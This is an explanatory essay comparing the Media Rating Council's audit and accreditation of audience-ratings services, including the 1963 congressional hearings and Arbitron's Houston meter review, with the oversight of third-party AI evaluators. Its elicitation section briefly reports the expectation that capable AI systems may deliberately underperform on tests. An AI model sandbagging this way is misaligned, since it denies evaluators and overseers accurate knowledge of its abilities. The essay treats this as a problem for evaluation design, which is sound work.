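# What the Oversight of Audience Ratings Suggests for Accrediting AI Evaluators

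## What do ratings firms and AI evaluators do, and what does accrediting them mean?

Audience ratings estimate how many people, and which people, watched a television program or listened to a radio station. Private firms such as Nielsen and Arbitron have produced them in the United States, and broadcasters and advertisers use them to set the price of advertising. Clients have long disputed the firms' methods. Since 1963, an industry body created at Congress's request, now called the Media Rating Council (MRC), has audited and accredited ratings services.

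Third-party AI evaluators, which are organizations separate from the developer, now test AI systems or review the developer's safety practices. Governments and AI companies are still deciding how to oversee these evaluators, and the history of audience ratings bears on three of their questions. The certification question is who may call itself an independent evaluator and what that approval means. The data question is what an evaluator may see inside a company and who may see the evaluator's own records. The conflict-of-interest question is who pays the evaluator and what keeps the payer from shaping the result.

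### How a rating becomes a price

A program's rating is the percentage of homes that watched it, out of all those that could have. Multiplying the rating by the total number of homes that could have watched gives the audience. Nielsen calls this total the universe estimate and, according to Next TV's *RatingsIntel*, produces it each September from census data and its own information. The last episode of M\*A\*S\*H, in 1983, holds the record with a rating of 60.2. About 83 million American homes had televisions at the time, so each rating point represented 830,000 homes, as EBSCO's *Understanding the Nielsen ratings* explains, and the episode reached roughly 50 million homes.

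A ratings firm estimates audiences from a panel, a sample of households or people whose viewing or listening it records and projects to the whole population. Napoli (2011), in *Ratings and Audience Measurement*, put Nielsen's national television panel at 12,000 homes out of more than 100 million, so each panel home stood for over 8,000 on average. If young households make up 10% of the country but only 5% of the panel, the firm can give each of them double weight. Some panel members fill in paper diaries. Others have a people meter, a device that records what is on and, if viewers remember to log in, who is watching.

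An audience estimate becomes a currency when buyers and sellers of advertising agree to price by it. Many figures describe how an ad performed, but AdExchanger's *AdExplainer* reserves the word "currency" for those on which people trade real money. A television deal specifies an amount of audience in a target group, such as adults aged 18 to 49, at a negotiated cost per thousand. After the ads run, the buyer compares the audience the ratings service reports with the audience the seller guaranteed. The seller makes up any shortfall with extra advertising time, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

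Buyers and sellers of advertising need to trade on the same ratings, known as a currency, and they are slow to replace one once they have it. CIMM's *Funding the Fiesta* (2026), a study for an industry coalition by two former executives who between them had worked for Nielsen, Arbitron and several rivals, examines why. Companies use ratings in planning software, financial forecasts, long historical series and even performers' contracts. If a new service reports larger audiences, sellers hope to earn more, while buyers want a lower price per thousand viewers so that their total spending stays the same. CIMM estimates that Nielsen still receives 85–90% of the industry's spending on national video currency. A currency can survive considerable doubt about its accuracy because buyers and sellers can trade more easily on one flawed figure than on two competing ones.

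### What an AI evaluator produces

AI evaluators' output is less uniform. In a capability test, the evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and reports the share that the model completes. In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to get past a system's protections, for instance by coaxing a model into helping with a cyberattack when its developer trained it to refuse. A review of a company's risk report may contain no score. The evaluator reads the company's written argument that a system is safe enough, checks the evidence and judges whether the conclusion follows.

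Government bodies do some of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. The paper, whose many authors include staff of several AI evaluators, distinguishes verification from evaluation, which are often confused. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organization that operates it. The audits the paper proposes would include both, draw on non-public information, and cover a company's security and decision-making as well as its models.

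### What a standard error covers

A rating and a success rate are both proportions from a sample, so the same formula gives the error due to chance in each. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* units has some property, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the sample's proportion typically falls from the population's.

In a simple random sample of 1,000 homes, a 5% rating has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval from roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. A program with a true rating of 5 would, by chance, measure 4.3 or lower about one time in six, and a seller who had guaranteed a 5 would then owe the advertiser roughly a seventh or more of the promised audience. Real deals are spread over many ads, so some of these errors average out. A random sample of 12,000 homes would cut the standard error to 0.2 points, and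 halving that would take 48,000 homes.

Small audiences are harder to measure precisely. In a panel of 12,000 homes, a rating of 0.1 means that only twelve were watching, so the standard error is nearly 30% of the estimate. Ratings have also fallen. *All in the Family* led the 1971–72 season with a rating of 34, whereas in 2023–24 only three shows averaged more than 1, according to CIMM.

Suppose an AI model completes 50 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. A second model that scored 55% might be no better. If the 100 tasks are really 20 sets of five near-copies, and a model passes or fails each set as a whole, the evaluator has only 20 independent observations and the standard error rises to 11 points. In a safeguard test, an evaluator who fails to break a protection in 100 independent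 attempts still cannot rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that such attempts succeed 3% of the time.

All of this covers only the error that comes from drawing homes at random. Homes that refuse to join a panel introduce a different error. Suppose that half of the homes a firm approaches agree to join, and that 5% of those watch a certain program, compared with 9% of the refusers. The true rating is 7, but the panel will show about 5, with a standard error of 0.7 points at 1,000 homes. A larger panel would reduce the standard error but still show about 5. Weighting helps to the extent that refusers behave like joiners of the same age, region and so on, but it also raises the standard error by counting a few homes many times over.

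Both problems still occur. In September 2025 the MRC told Nielsen that it had to improve four things to keep accreditation for its main national television service, according to TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service*. These included the underrepresentation of groups such as Hispanic viewers in the panel and a weighting process that the MRC wanted simpler, with lower standard errors. Broadcasters use ratings to decide what to cancel, as well as to price ads. Napoli points out that when a panel has too few members of some group, the programs that group prefers look less popular than they are and may be canceled. The MRC's *Minimum Standards For Media Rating Research* (2011) therefore requires a ratings report to give standard errors, name the major errors that do not come from sampling, and show how many homes the service selected and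 how many supplied usable data.

An AI test doesn't have the problem of households refusing to take part, but someone has to choose its tasks, and there is no census of tasks to weight them against. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this difficulty in a simulation of the market for AI models. Each simulated model has six capabilities, including reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, measures a weighted sum of the six plus random noise. Adding items to the benchmark reduces the noise but doesn't change the weights. In a simplified case with two capabilities, a model with 0.9 on reasoning and 0.5 on safety scores 0.82 on a benchmark that gives reasoning 80% of the weight. The same model is worth 0.70 to a customer who cares equally about both, and adding items doesn't close that gap.

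Secrecy does not reliably close the gap between scores and user satisfaction either. When the simulated evaluator kept its test items and their weights private, the gap narrowed on most benchmarks and widened on a few. Dave and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses about real markets, and the simulation is too simplified to support stronger claims. But the arithmetic of the weights applies to any test whose mix of tasks differs from the use people make of the result.

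A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get it to succeed, which researchers call elicitation. Prompts, tools, time and the number of attempts all affect the result. If a model has an even chance of success on each independent try at every task, it will score about 50% with one try per task and about 87.5% when one success in three tries is enough. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is more informative for someone who wants to know whether a dangerous ability exists. A half-hearted test yields a low score that is easy to mistake for evidence that the ability is absent. Brundage and colleagues also expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform below their ability on purpose. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not solve that problem.

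### Who checks the measurer

Ratings and AI testing can both be described in three layers. The bottom layer is the party being measured, a broadcaster or an AI developer. The middle layer is the measurer, a ratings firm or an AI evaluator. The top layer is a body that checks the measurer. The MRC does this for American ratings. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors," a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval and which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

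Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and approval, a measurer is a third party if it is independent of whoever supplies the thing being assessed and has no interest in that thing as a user. An outside consultant working under the supplier's control counts as the supplier. The vocabulary distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent firm may still not be impartial if it hopes to be hired again next year.

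The words for approval cause more confusion. ISO/IEC define audit, certification and accreditation. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, reproduces the definition of designation from the 2004 edition of the ISO/IEC standard. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains what registration means in the professions. Most of the examples in the table come from *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a US government primer.

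| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone gathers evidence and judges objectively how far a product, process or organization meets stated requirements | Accountants examine a ratings service |
| Certification | A third party attests that a product, process, system or person meets requirements | The Energy Star label on appliances |
| Accreditation | A third party attests that a testing, inspecting or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent | Approval of a testing laboratory |
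| Designation | A government authorizes a body to carry out specified assessments | The US communications regulator approves private certifiers of radio equipment |
| Registration | An authority admits a person to a register after checking skills and experience against professional standards | Law and dentistry |

The body that decides on accreditation can leave the audit to someone else. Outside accountants audit each ratings service every year, and the Media Rating Council (MRC) uses their findings to decide whether to accredit it, according to the MRC's *Audit and Accreditation Process*. The MRC uses "accreditation" more loosely than ISO/IEC do. It accredits individual ratings services, which are products, so "certification" might fit better in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. In a broader sense that covers both uses, accreditation is an overseeing body's decision that a measurer or its service meets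 published standards.

Designation guarantees the least on its own, because it is a grant of authority that a government may make with or without requiring proof of competence. The US workplace safety agency does require proof, recognizing private testing laboratories only if they comply with two ISO/IEC standards and with its own additional policies.

### Conformance and validity

Auditors and accreditors compare what they examine with a stated requirement, so the meaning of their findings depends on that requirement. Conformance means following a stated method or standard. Validity means that the method measures what people take its results to show. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the difference with a coffee pot. If a standard covers the cord but not the heating element, buyers can't learn from it whether the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory applies it.

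A ratings service can mail every diary on schedule and enter every page correctly but still get the audience wrong, because people misremember what they watched. Similarly, an AI evaluator can follow its protocol exactly and report the right percentage, but the tasks may have little to do with the danger it is trying to assess.

The MRC's stated aims include both ideas. It wants to secure measurement that is "valid, reliable and effective," while its audits are meant to inform users whether a service conforms to the MRC's criteria. Those criteria partly address validity. Under the 2011 standards, a sample must reflect, to a reasonable degree, the population the service claims to measure, and the service must be able to defend its weighting and adjustments with empirical analysis. Accreditation can therefore be real evidence of accuracy, but only on the points the standard covers, and even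 perfect conformance with an undemanding standard shows little.

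## Why did ratings firms come under oversight in the 1960s?

Before 1930, American advertisers bought radio time without knowing how many people were listening. Networks and stations made widely varying claims about their audiences, sometimes based on fan mail. Over the next twenty years, three services, one after another, produced the ratings that advertisers and networks relied on. The last belonged to the A. C. Nielsen Company, which by 1963 received 90% of spending on national radio and television ratings, according to Time.

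### From telephone calls to household meters

Archibald Crossley, a market researcher, began the first ratings service in March 1930. His interviewers telephoned homes in 50 cities and asked what the family had heard on the radio in the past 24 hours. According to *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988), 49 advertisers paid up to $70 a month each for the first year. The book is an insider's history, since Beville joined the NBC network as a statistician the month the service began and later served on the Broadcast Rating Council. The advertisers' national association endorsed the service but would not finance it. From 1933 the subscribers ran the service through a nonprofit, the Cooperative Analysis of Broadcasting (CAB), which hired Crossley's firm to do the interviewing.

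Crossley's method depended on memory, and it reached only homes with telephones, which in the mid-1930s meant 31% of families. In 1934, C. E. Hooper and a partner launched a rival service that solved the first problem by asking, "Were you listening to the radio just now?" Magazine publishers funded it because they were losing advertising to radio and thought Crossley's ratings were too high. Hooper's ratings were lower for most programs. He soon found better customers in the radio networks, which the CAB did not accept as subscribers until 1937.

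Hooper published a list of the top programs every month, and his ratings began to appear in contracts. In 1946 Bing Crosby won the right to record his show in advance, on the condition that he return to live broadcasts if his rating fell below 12. When CBS took Jack Benny from NBC in 1949, it promised his sponsor $3,000 a week for every ratings point he lost in the move. Time reported that sponsors usually canceled shows with low ratings, so new shows often ended before they could find an audience.

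The CAB adopted Hooper's method in 1944, but Hooper's ratings were still about 20% higher than the CAB's on average. Hans Zeisel, a researcher at the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, traced the gap to three differences in procedure. Hooper's interviewers let the telephone ring six times before recording that nobody was home, while the CAB's gave up after four. The other two differences concerned busy lines and listeners who could not name the program. Zeisel's findings damaged the CAB badly. Its members voted in 1946 to continue, but by then the networks were paying much of its costs, and at least three of them said they would leave. The CAB closed that July.

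Hooper called telephone homes in only 36 cities, and 34 of them had a television station by the late 1940s, so his sample lost radio listeners to television faster than the country did. Arthur Nielsen had meanwhile bought the rights to the Audimeter, a device invented by two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recorded on tape when a radio was on and where the dial was set. Nielsen spent nearly ten years and $2 million developing it, largely out of his profits from tracking food and drug sales. Early models stopped keeping accurate time whenever the power failed, which happened within four weeks in over 40% of test homes. By April 1949 his sample covered areas with 97% of American homes, so he could project his results to the nation. Large advertisers and the networks subscribed, and in March 1950 Hooper sold his national ratings to Nielsen.

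The meter worked in homes without telephones and did not rely on listeners to remember what they had heard. But it measured sets rather than people, so a radio playing in an empty room counted as an audience.

Local ratings remained competitive. Hooper kept his city radio reports. Pulse, founded by Sydney Roslow, sent interviewers to prompt people's memories with a list of programs. The American Research Bureau (ARB), later Arbitron, asked families to keep diaries of their viewing, which required no equipment in the home and suited small markets. Its customers were mostly stations. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1963) reported that ARB's director, James Seiler, told Congress the firm took in $3.1 million in 1962, nearly all of it from local television reports. Seiler guessed that ARB led Nielsen by about 60 to 40 in that business but had only about a tenth of the national market.

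### Why one national service remained

Ratings firms sold the same report to as many subscribers as possible, because a sample cost much the same to run for ten customers as for a hundred. This favored the largest firm. A single large sample is also more precise than two small ones. Pooling two random samples of 1,000 homes would cut the standard error of a 5% rating from 0.7 points to 0.5. When rival services' ratings differed, as Hooper's and the CAB's had by 20%, buyers and sellers had two figures to argue over.

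Many in the industry had asked for a single national ratings service, and after 1950 Nielsen was the only one, so customers who doubted its ratings had no alternative. The next year Nielsen nearly doubled its charge to CBS, from $56,000 to $100,000, in return for a larger sample and faster reports. Broadcasting (1963) reported in its account of the hearings that Nielsen had about 90% of the television networks' ratings business by 1963 and had dropped ABC as a client when the network would not accept a new type of service.

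Customers tried for years to check the figures themselves. In 1950 the manager of a San Francisco radio station took out a full-page advertisement proposing a test of whether Hooper or Pulse measured audiences accurately. A committee of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) drew up a study and estimated its cost at $140,000, but never carried it out. The Advertising Research Foundation designed its own test a few years later and didn't carry that out either. Broadcasters then took their complaints to Congress.

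### The statisticians and the trade commission

The Senate held a one-day hearing on ratings in 1958. In March 1960 Oren Harris, an Arkansas Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, asked the American Statistical Association to evaluate the ratings firms' methods. The committee published the association's report as *Evaluation of statistical methods used in obtaining broadcast ratings* (1961).

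The statisticians, led by William Madow, studied seven services and found them on balance to be "doing a reasonably good technical piece of work," according to Broadcasting's *Ratings majors sign FTC consent order* (1963). Errors in national samples tended to cancel out, though some firms' sampling could cause significant errors in local ratings. *Washington Week* (1961), in the trade magazine Sponsor, judged that their review had seriously set back any full congressional investigation and that Harris no longer planned one.

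The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, had opened its own investigation in April 1960. It charged Nielsen, Pulse and ARB with presenting estimates as exact measurements. By the commission's account, Nielsen and Pulse had implied that their program ratings were accurate to a tenth of a percent, and all three had implied that they used probability samples, in which every home has a known chance of selection, when they did not. According to the complaints listed in Broadcasting, Nielsen and ARB did not disclose how many homes refused to take part, and Pulse raised its count of sets in use by 20% for morning programs and by 40% for afternoons and evenings, without research to support either figure. If those were proportional increases, a measured evening audience of 30% of homes would have become 42%. Such an increase need not change any station's rank, but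 it makes the whole medium look bigger to advertisers.

The three firms signed consent orders in December 1962 without admitting that they had broken the law. They agreed to stop overstating their accuracy and to explain their methods more fully. The orders did not require them to change those methods, and ARB said it would revise the text accompanying its reports but keep its sampling, fieldwork and processing the same.

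### What the House investigators found

Madow's committee had evaluated statistical methods, but Harris's staff spent more than a year examining whether the firms followed the methods they described. Public hearings opened on March 5, 1963, before a subcommittee that Harris also chaired. The subcommittee wanted to know, as Time put it, whether the firms "say what they do and do what they say."

At least one small ratings firm could not prove that it had done the fieldwork for the surveys it sold. Robert S. Conlan Associates of Kansas City sold 268 radio surveys in 1962, and its president agreed that the fieldwork had cost an average of $17 a survey. The company paid its telephone interviewers in cash, kept no receipts and destroyed their reports, sometimes on the day it finished the survey. For four of eight surveys it had sold in Tucson, investigators could find nobody who had made the calls.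 One woman said to have done a survey there had been in the hospital in traction then. Conlan's owners denied ever selling a survey without fieldwork, but they could produce no records to support this. The investigators had checked only two of the nine cities on the company's list.

Videodex, a New York firm, had told the investigators in 1961 that it had a national sample of 9,200 homes, compared with 1,200 for Nielsen. Its president, Allan Jay, now testified that the national service had ended in 1958 and that the firm drew on old diaries stored in a Chicago warehouse. The warehouse company told investigators that Videodex's account had been dormant since 1956. Jay later sent the subcommittee letters from clients and insisted that he had not misled it.

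The findings about established firms were less dramatic but more important. Hooper's company claimed at least 900 responses in each radio survey. Its interviewers asked what people were listening to now and what they had heard 15 minutes earlier, and the reports then grouped the answers by half hour, so each person counted twice. That left 450 people at most, and other statistical corrections brought the effective sample below 300. Hooper's president agreed with this analysis. A 10% rating has a standard error of 1 percentage point with a sample of 900 people and 1.7 points with a sample of 300.

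Nielsen's report on Louisville television for March 1962 gave a sample of 205 homes, but on average only 123.4 of them had supplied usable data. ARB's report on the same city claimed and used 160 homes. Nielsen's witnesses replied that the reports explained the figure of 205, and that the difference between the two firms' samples was unimportant. The margins of error suggest that sample size did matter. A rating of 20 has a 95% interval of about 14.5 to 25.5 with a random sample of 205 homes, and about 13 to 27 with 123. The subcommittee estimated the range at 12 to 27.

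Louisville was not typical, however. Nielsen submitted a table of its 778 local reports for 1962, and only 47 had samples more than 5% below the firm's target of 150 homes. Still, Nielsen published each report before it knew whether the sample had fallen short, and it gave no rebates when one did.

The committee's lawyer, Robert Richardson, then produced tapes from Louisville homes with Audimeters. One set had been on continuously from November 6 to the afternoon of November 14, 1961. "The people in that house never sleep," said John Moss, a California Democrat. Nielsen used meter readings to adjust the results from its diaries, so faulty readings could also affect results from homes without meters. Henry Rahmel, the Nielsen executive who answered most of the questions, said that the adjustments were small and that the committee's staff had picked its examples to make a point. He had some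 justification, since the Louisville evidence covered only eleven meters. But the tapes did show that a meter can't detect whether anyone is watching.

In a 1962 memo, Warren Cordell, Nielsen's chief statistician, told the company's founder that Nielsen had preferred to keep investigators from learning "some of our vital weaknesses." Cordell testified that he wrote the memo to get more money for research, and that he got it. When asked what the weaknesses were, he named small radio samples, a failure to measure battery-powered radios, and delays in drawing new samples while the firm waited for census figures. Nielsen had dropped its radio report earlier in the month he testified because of the first two problems.

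ARB came out best, partly because Seiler was candid. Shown ratings of 22 and 26 for two competing Louisville stations, he agreed that the error ranges were roughly 15 to 29 and 19 to 33, so the difference meant nothing. Random samples of about 150 homes would give ranges that wide. ARB had also let clients inspect its procedures, as had Hooper, but this openness created a security problem. Two investigators and a secretary had used the material open to clients to work out whom the firms would survey next, with 88% accuracy in Hooper's case. A dishonest station could have done the same and courted those homes. Both firms promised at once to restrict what clients could see.

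### How broadcasters came to set up a council

Harris warned during the hearings that Congress would have to legislate if broadcasters, advertisers and research firms could not ensure an adequate service. Moss suggested that regulating ratings might matter more than the regulation of broadcasting by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). On May 23, eleven weeks after the hearings opened, the NAB's leaders outlined a plan for a Broadcast Rating Council that would set standards, audit the ratings services and accredit those that passed. They also proposed research on methods, which the industry had twice failed to carry out in the 1950s.

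Stations had more to fear from federal regulators than the ratings firms did, because they needed federal licenses. In June the FCC told stations to take reasonable precautions to ensure the ratings they quoted were valid, and said it would consider any FTC order against a station when deciding whether the station served the public interest. This probably helps explain why the broadcasters led the reform and Nielsen had to be persuaded to join.

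Nielsen at first wanted only audits and resisted accreditation and standards, according to Television Digest (1963). Unlike an audit, accreditation would let a council of Nielsen's customers reject its methods even if it followed them faithfully. Nielsen also objected to the cost. Under the NAB's proposal, users would pay the auditors' fees and the ratings firms would pay their own internal costs. Nielsen expected the internal costs to be the larger share, in what it called a "generally unprofitable business," Television Digest reported. In April, A. C. Nielsen Jr. had told the House subcommittee in a statement that the company lost money on five of its six services. Harris rejected the statement as unsworn and "self-serving," according to Broadcasting.

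Nielsen gave way in August 1963 and applied for accreditation. Every other major ratings firm had already agreed. The subcommittee's staff were weighing their recommendations that month and wanted assurance that the NAB could speak for the whole industry, so a refusal by Nielsen would have strengthened the case for a law. Broadcasting's *Rogers of Florida takes 'sounding' on ratings situation* (1963) reported that Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat on the subcommittee, still complained in November that reform was dragging and that Nielsen was not cooperating.

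By the end of December the council had a corporate charter and an executive director, the research consultant Kenneth Baker, who would start on January 1, according to Broadcasting's *Baker to direct Broadcast Rating Council* (1963). The associations of advertisers and advertising agencies chose to remain observers, so the people who used the ratings to sell advertising would govern the body that checked those ratings. Before the first audit, ARB enlarged its samples by an average of 59% and raised its prices, and only about a dozen subscribers declined to renew, Television Digest reported.

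### Why Congress did not pass a law

Harris's subcommittee took 30 days of testimony, ending in September 1964. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce published the subcommittee's conclusions in *Broadcast ratings* in January 1966. As Beville summarizes them, the subcommittee advised against a statute "at this time at least." It held that the FTC and FCC could already act against deceptive ratings and their misuse, and that industry self-regulation was the best answer to the remaining problems. It expected that broadcasters would have to lead, because ratings firms might accept oversight "as a necessary evil" but were unlikely to regulate themselves unprompted. It also called for continued congressional oversight. *History of MRC*, by the council's modern successor, the Media Rating Council, reports the preference for self-regulation but omits both the qualifier "at this time"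 and the call for Congress's continued involvement.

The subcommittee credited the improvements of the previous three years "primarily, if not entirely" to its own work. The claim was self-serving, but the chronology supports it. Broadcasters and advertisers had complained about ratings since 1950 but had produced only two research designs, neither of which was used. Under the threat of legislation, they created a council within a year. The subcommittee was betting that the council would keep working after the threat had faded.

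Its reliance on existing law was weaker. Conlan's president testified that the FTC had investigated his company in January 1962 and he had heard nothing since. Harris said that the FTC had acted against the three large firms only two months before his hearings, although the Senate had given it material after 1958. Voluntary accreditation could not fill this gap, because a firm that invented its surveys had no reason to apply. The council was better suited to firms like Nielsen, which had a reputation to protect and real fieldwork to inspect.

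The council could only withhold or withdraw its approval, whereas a statute could have made audits compulsory and penalized firms that failed them. Losing approval hurts a ratings firm only if customers are willing to stop using its numbers, and they might not be if the whole national market relies on one firm's ratings. About forty years later, a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing urged Congress to add "meaningful enforcement power" to the council's oversight, arguing that companies needing television ratings still had no other supplier.

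## How does the Media Rating Council accredit a ratings service?

The council could do little more than withhold its approval, so how it made decisions mattered a great deal. It publishes standards, hires outside accountants to audit each ratings service against them, and has users of ratings vote on the result. Arbitron's radio service in Houston went through this process between 2004 and 2007. Arbitron had measured radio there with paper diaries and wanted to replace them with the Portable People Meter (PPM), a device that panel members carry and that picks up inaudible codes in broadcasts.

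*Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Ivie ran the MRC and was defending it before a House committee, but he attached its by-laws, its standards and a timeline for each PPM market, and these documents support most of the details in his account.

### Applying

A firm applies for accreditation of a particular service. It agrees to supply complete information, follow the MRC's Minimum Standards, submit to an audit every year and pay for it. It also answers a questionnaire about its methods.

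In Houston the work began in 2004 with a pre-audit, a trial examination that shows a firm where its service falls short. The rules for pre-audits are now stricter. Under the Media Rating Council's *MRC Policy Updates* (2023), a first-time applicant must have a pre-audit if its product measures digital media, and the MRC encourages one for other products. The firm must first state that it intends in good faith to complete a full audit. A first-time applicant may keep the pre-audit report from the MRC's members, but if it drops out before the full audit, the MRC's staff may show them the report. This makes it riskier for a firm to use a pre-audit only to learn about its weaknesses in private.

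The MRC's website lists applicants as "in process." Applicants may repeat that phrase in their marketing but need MRC staff to agree before they say more, since customers could easily mistake an application for an endorsement.

### The Minimum Standards

The council's first standards took effect on March 31, 1964. The current version, dated December 2011, has thirteen rules on ethics and operations, twenty on disclosure and five on electronic delivery.

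The operational rules cover the daily work of producing ratings. A firm must give its field staff written instructions and tell them that someone will check their work, but not when or where. It must try to keep broadcasters' employees and their households out of its samples, and must look for and remove fabricated answers. The disclosure rules cover records as well as published reports. A firm must keep its diaries and interviews for at least eleven months, along with a record of every refusal and every failed attempt to reach someone. Conlan Associates, which destroyed its interviewers' reports, could not have met that rule. The electronic delivery rules apply to the software customers use to read the data. The software must prevent customers from altering the raw figures or identifying panel members, and must warn them when an estimate rests on too few people or comes from a statistical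 model.

These standards set no minimum sample size or response rate and no maximum standard error. The MRC judges whether a service's response rates are reasonable for its method. For the PPM, the reviewers looked at monthly charts showing the share of panelists aged 18 to 34 who supplied usable data on an average day in each city. Without fixed thresholds, the same standards can cover diaries, meters and telephone interviews, but a firm can't tell from them alone whether it will pass. It also can't rely on a competitor's approval, because under the MRC's rules no single vote sets a precedent.

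The MRC has since published more than two dozen guidelines and standards for particular media and problems, such as social media and fraudulent web traffic. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) found that these documents already covered quality control, monitoring and disclosure for AI models used inside ratings services, but that in several other areas they had no defined metrics or needed specific minimum requirements.

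### The audit

Certified public accountants (CPAs) carry out the audit. Under the Media Rating Council's *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008), only the MRC may select and engage them, they must be independent of the firm they examine, and they must normally give an opinion on whether the service complies with the standards. In 2009 Ernst & Young audited every service that relied on samples, using a team that did no other work. Many other companies have offered to do audits, but Ivie turns them away if they are not CPA firms, according to Next TV's *Built With Accuracy in Mind*.

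Accountants are well suited to checking whether a firm did what it said it did, and the main failure at the small firms in 1963 was that they had not. It is less obvious that accountants can judge whether a method measures listening accurately. Ernst & Young's specialized team partly answers that concern, and the research executives who read the audit can also judge the method.

The auditors examine every significant step in producing a rating, including work done by contractors. Their reports can run to 400 pages. The table compares what they test with what the firm must disclose to all its customers.

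| Stage | What auditors test | What customers must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sample | Sample design, selection and recruitment | The list or source the sample came from, how the firm selected from it, and response rates |
| The resulting sample | Its makeup by demographic group | Respondents in each group compared with the population, and any special treatment used to recruit groups such as young people |
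| Collecting data | Fieldwork and the accuracy of meters, diaries or interviews | The survey technique and the dates of the survey |
| Processing | Editing, tabulation and computer processing | Editing rules, weighting and other adjustments, and how the firm fills in missing answers |
| Publishing | Ratings calculations and the firm's own disclosures | The smallest sample the firm will report on, known errors, and when it reissues data |

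The audit in Houston ran from 2005 into 2006, with a separate audit of the meter technology.

### The review and the votes

An audit committee of MRC members reads the draft audit report, which they must keep confidential, and questions the auditors. Any member of the radio committee with a business or professional interest in the service may join, and the staff try to have each part of the industry represented. The ratings firm can reply in the report or in a separate letter. In the All Access interview *George Ivie*, Ivie described "a lot of back and forth" and often many rounds of communication before the committee made a recommendation.

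The MRC's staff then recommend whether to accredit, and the audit committee votes. Its decision goes to the executive director, who passes it on with his own assessment. The full radio committee votes next, and then the board of directors makes the final decision. If the executive director disagrees with the committees, he must call a board meeting to discuss it. A member with a vested interest in the outcome may join the discussion but can't vote.

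Each member organization appoints one director, so the board is large, with about 115 people in 2009. Audit committee members must hear the auditors' presentation before they can vote, while directors need only understand the committee's recommendation. Most directors therefore vote on the judgment of a smaller group that studied the evidence, and that group and the staff probably have more influence than the one-member-one-vote rule suggests.

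The board accredited the Houston service in January 2007, eleven months after the audit review and after Arbitron had taken what the MRC's timeline calls "extensive actions" to fix problems. Arbitron began selling the service as Houston's radio currency that June. Getting such problems fixed is much of what an audit can achieve, and a count of approvals and refusals would not show it.

According to a letter that Ivie (2023) sent to Media Monitors, a company that tracks when advertisements air, accreditation attests that the service's statistics comply with the Minimum Standards, with the procedures the company described in its questionnaire, and with the procedures in its manuals and reports. The last two tests check whether the company follows its own account of its methods, as Harris's subcommittee had done with the ratings firms in 1963.

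### Keeping accreditation and losing it

A service keeps its accreditation only as long as it passes its annual audits. The Houston service had gone through three more audits by September 2009, and the MRC still required improvements.

A firm that is changing its methods can ask for a pause in its accreditation, called a hiatus. Nielsen, which bought Arbitron in 2013, told clients in July 2026 that the accreditation of its radio diary service would be on hiatus for six months while it updated its methods, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Audio Updating Methods, Puts Diary Accreditation On Hiatus* (2026).

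The MRC can suspend accreditation if operational problems or material noncompliance with the standards harm a service. It must give the firm 30 days' notice that a suspension is possible, according to HispanicAd's *MRC to suspend Nielsen accreditation* (2021), which covered the suspension of accreditation for Nielsen's national television service. The MRC can also withdraw accreditation entirely. Either step entitles the firm to a formal hearing. A firm whose application fails can also appeal, and the dispute may go to arbitration.

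The MRC has used these powers. In September 2026 it revoked the accreditation of Nielsen's PPM service in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Jacksonville, according to *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets* (Coats, 2026). *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (MediaPost, 2026) reported a total of nearly two dozen markets, including those where the MRC denied accreditation.

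### Why accreditation attaches to a service

The MRC accredits each service separately, so those four revocations did not end accreditation for every service Nielsen sells. The same meter can work well in one city and badly in another, depending on the quality of the panel. In Houston, the MRC at first accredited some of the PPM's television data along with its radio data. By December 2009 the television data was no longer accredited, and Arbitron was not seeking accreditation for it. Media Monitors' accreditation is even narrower, covering pre-recorded commercials and public service announcements of at least 15 seconds that air at least twice within eight days.

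This precision is useful only if customers notice it. Accreditation of one service may lend credibility to a firm's other services, so the standards require the firm to put distinctive covers on reports from unaccredited services and state their status prominently. Digital advertising has had a similar problem with "brand safety" tools, which are meant to keep advertisements away from offensive material. For years, some vendors used the term for products that checked only keywords or web domains. In October 2025, PPC Land reported, the MRC restricted the term to vendors that could analyze the images, video and audio themselves. The MRC had defined that kind of analysis about seven years earlier, in a 2018 guideline.

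An accreditation can also become misleading when a firm changes its method. The standards forbid a firm to experiment on a live survey unless independent tests have already indicated that the effect on its ratings will be minimal. The firm must tell subscribers in advance about changes that could significantly affect the ratings, and estimate the size of the effect. A material change also leads to a new review. This protects customers, but an audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for large operations, so a firm may find it cheaper to keep an outdated method that is already accredited.

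### Who the members are

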